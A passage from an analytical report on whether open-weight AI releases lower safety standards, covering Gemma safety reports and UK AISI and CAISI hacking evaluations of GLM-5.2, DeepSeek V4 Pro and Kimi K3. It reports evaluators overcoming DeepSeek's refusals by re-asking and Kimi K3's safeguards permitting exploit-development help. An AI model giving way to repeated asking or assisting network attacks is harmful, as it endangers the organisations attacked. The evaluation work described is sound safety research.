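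The comparison was fairly favourable to Google's argument, because the other models were more powerful than its own and a skilled attacker has little reason to switch to a weaker model. But Google did not name the larger models, measure the difference or consider who could run them. The larger models were a poor substitute for people whose machines could not run them, and Gemma 3 could reach those people because Google had designed it to work on standard hardware.

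Google also had evidence that didn't depend on other companies. It tested Gemma 3 with multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and separately on chemical hazards, and found that the model knew little. If that result was right, Google could also have justified the release against a fixed baseline. But the tests measured only knowledge, and Google did not report how much a person could achieve with the model.

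The same release contains a possible sign of weaker precautions. Google had tested earlier Gemma models for abilities relevant to extreme risks, but chose a "streamlined" set of tests for Gemma 3. A ratchet could produce this, since a developer has less reason to test a model carefully if it expects the release to change nothing. But Google gave a different reason, which was that thorough tests of a more capable model often provide enough assurance about a less capable one. That reasoning would hold even if the more capable model were closed.

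Google no longer made this argument for Gemma 4. It released the 31-billion-parameter version on 2 April 2026, according to NVIDIA's (2026) model catalogue, and published the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) in July. Its safety section says that Google must continuously weigh the benefits of openness against malicious use, but does not mention larger open models. Google did not explain the change. One possible reason is that the argument had become awkward, because Google now reported that human raters found Gemma 4 on par with much larger open models. The smallest Gemma 4 also roughly matched the largest Gemma 3 with about a tenth of the parameters.

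Dropping the comparison left readers with neither a marginal nor an absolute measure of the dangers that matter most in decisions about open weights. Google wrote that Gemma 4 goes through the same safety evaluations as its closed Gemini models, and reported large improvements over Gemma 3 in avoiding harmful content in tests run with the safety filters off. But the safety section has no results for a tampered model, and none on knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, which the Gemma 3 report did include.

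### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2024 the NTIA had only commenters' guesses about how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Researchers have since measured the delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025 update) puts it at less than a year, shorter than before.

A more exact measurement, for hacking, comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* appeared in July 2026 and covers two open models that were candidates for the most capable at hacking when they came out, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. For each, AISI looked for an earlier closed model that performed about as well:

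*lag = release date of the open model − release date of the comparable closed model*

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability, attacking a website or figuring out how a program works without seeing its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight require an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

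The second kind of test used simulated networks. In the main one, The Last Ones, an attacker has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model usually made ten runs and could process up to 100 million tokens, or fragments of text, per run.

| Open model | Comparable closed model on short tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
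|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | As far as Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Not as far as Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag has clearly shortened on the short tasks, but much less clearly on the simulated network, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence, since it has fewer networks than short tasks and can't always tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

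The method is also rather coarse. Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. If GLM-5.2 had scored somewhat lower on the short tasks, its nearest match might have been the older model, and the lag would have been seven months instead of four. The earlier range comes from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail, so outsiders can't check how comparable the two measurements are. The results apply only to hacking, and AISI thinks they slightly underestimate the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

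A lag in months does not measure risk either. If closed models improve quickly, an open model four months behind may be further behind in ability than one eight months behind in a slower period. In April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. It warned that it could not predict from its measurement whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

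Price may matter as much as the delay. At advertised rates, one full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. AISI used other hosting companies for the open models, so the real costs may differ. A developer that compared only test scores would see nothing new in a model that made an existing ability 70 times cheaper.

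DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards hardly hindered AISI. The model occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

AISI planned to repeat the measurement on Kimi K3 once Moonshot had published the weights. Before then, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the version Moonshot was hosting. They published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights.

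UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and much worse than the best American models. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, it scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of its own choice on the target, which is the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

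Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of its ten runs. All four publicly released models that had done this in earlier tests were closed. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The Last Ones has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built into the network, so it is much easier to attack than a well-protected company's network.

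Chance could have affected these results considerably. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. By the rough formula for pass-or-fail questions, a score of 32% on 41 tasks has a margin of error of about 14 points in either direction, more than the 8-point lead over GLM-5.2. The uncertainty about that lead is probably smaller, because both models faced the same tasks and ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. The two tests also agree in direction.

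The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards "allow assistance with agentic cyber exploit development" and did not stop the model from attempting attacks. They did not need to tamper with the model first. They tested only hacking, so the assessment does not show how Kimi K3 responds to requests about biological weapons.

The evaluators tested the American models with the hosts' safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. The results therefore show how far Kimi K3 trails the best closed models in ability. They exaggerate the disadvantage to an attacker of using Kimi K3, because an attacker would have to get past the closed models' safeguards before using their greater ability.

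Moonshot released the weights anyway. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* (Callahan, 2026) reported by 30 July that they were online, and TechInformed added that they came with a custom licence. A licence can bind law-abiding companies, but it does little to stop someone already breaking into networks.

Kimi K3 was a visible step forward from GLM-5.2, then the most capable open model at hacking, and it could do something no earlier open model had done in the institutes' tests. A moving baseline therefore does not explain its release well. A developer that strictly followed a rule based on existing open models would have had a reason to stop and investigate.

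Kimi K3's release makes the next one easier to justify. If a later open model reached step 18 on average, it would get seven steps further than GLM-5.2 but only one step further than Kimi K3. Open models have continued to improve. A 29 October report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes how GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

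### Developers who publish no comparison

Most open models have no published risk comparison that could have influenced their release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, proposes four evaluation practices suited to the particular risks of open weights. It uses them as criteria to review 37 families of open models from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

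This fits Casper and colleagues' finding that only OpenAI had reported testing a tampered model, though Casper also worked on the RAND study. *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025), part of a review of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, recorded that GLM-4.6 and Qwen3 came without safeguards designed to resist tampering.

These findings make a formal ratchet less likely among the developers who matter most for it. The strongest open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese; RedMonk (2026), a technology analysis firm, counts Thinking Machines' Inkling and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the rare exceptions. A shift in the baseline can't lead a developer that never compares its model with the baseline to relax its standards, but that developer's releases can still shift the baseline for those who do compare.

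When OpenAI released gpt-oss, all three open models in its comparison came from developers who had published much less about risk and had reported no test like OpenAI's. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, objected that OpenAI had used "a moving target", tied to OpenAI's internal framework and without outside oversight. They noted that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability within weeks, again without comparable evaluations. OpenAI's testing did not lead the developers in its comparison to publish more about risk.

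### Whether earlier releases lowered the bar

Google and OpenAI come closest to saying that existing models affected a release decision. Google cited the availability of larger open models as a reason to expect little harm from three Gemma releases. OpenAI wrote in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) that its results, including the comparison with open models, contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

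Neither company said that it would have kept its model private without the comparison to existing models. If OpenAI was right that gpt-oss stayed below its fixed High level, the model would have passed that test without being compared to DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2. But because the thresholds are undisclosed, outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. If it was close, the comparison might have mattered more than the published account suggests.

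It would be easier to detect developers using the clauses that let them lower their safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI promised to publicly acknowledge any use of its clause, and there is no public sign that it has used it. Anthropic said in February 2026 that careless developers were not yet setting the pace. There is thus no known case of these clauses causing a ratchet. They were written mainly for closed models, and a developer of open models doesn't need such a clause if its ordinary assessment already takes competitors' models into account, as Microsoft's does.

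An earlier release can also cause a later one without changing anyone's view of acceptable risk. DeepSeek published the weights of an impressive model in December 2024, and 33 days later NVIDIA's market value fell by more than half a trillion dollars, as RedMonk recounts. Rival companies and governments had an obvious reason to respond. Microsoft (2026) and other companies signed an open letter arguing that open weights strengthen competition and extend American technological leadership. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) describes American and Chinese developers using open models to gain influence, and recommends that the United States give its own open models stronger support.

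This kind of pressure could produce the same series of releases as a ratchet, but it needs a different remedy. A fixed baseline would stop some releases if developers publish because a competitor's model made theirs look safe enough. But if they publish to win customers or influence, changing the baseline in a safety framework would do little unless the framework could prevent a release. There are many public statements about competition, but almost no evidence of a company changing its mind because the baseline had moved.

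Technical progress also explains part of the shrinking lag. Gemma 4's smallest version shows how quickly developers have learned to get the same ability from fewer parameters, which makes capable models cheaper to run, so more people can use them. Developers can also distill closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was weaker at the hardest hacking tasks. Either method can bring open models closer to closed ones without any developer weakening a safeguard.

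### Developers who became more careful

If there were a ratchet, a single company would also test less, use weaker safeguards or release models it would once have withheld as more alternatives became available. The three American companies in the table don't consistently follow that pattern.

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests, although capable Chinese models were already online. The delay suggests that OpenAI didn't think the available substitutes made testing pointless. But OpenAI also had its reputation to protect, so the delay doesn't prove that the company gave the substitutes little weight.

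Meta went from open to closed releases and back. It published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, but kept its first Muse Spark models closed while anyone could download strong Chinese ones. When it published Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it added safety training for the open version. Meta's move from open to closed would be surprising if each open release simply made the next one more acceptable. But a company may close a model to sell access to it, so the closed period is evidence of greater caution only if risk was among Meta's reasons.

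Google tested Gemma 3 less than its predecessors. With Gemma 4, it reported a safer model and no longer argued that similar models were already available. In November 2026 Z.AI, which develops the GLM models, put its name to the risk framework by Tse and colleagues. Whether Z.AI applies the framework to its next release will be better evidence of its intentions than the document.

All of this evidence comes from companies that at least occasionally explain their decisions. A developer that quietly skipped a round of data filtering because its competitors had done so would leave no public trace, and most of the 37 families in the RAND review come from developers who publish too little for anyone to notice. An outsider would need to compare what a company had planned to test, filter or withhold before a competitor's release with what it did afterwards. METR and other evaluators already see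 confidential material at a few American companies, but no outsider is known to have such access at the companies whose open models now set the baseline.
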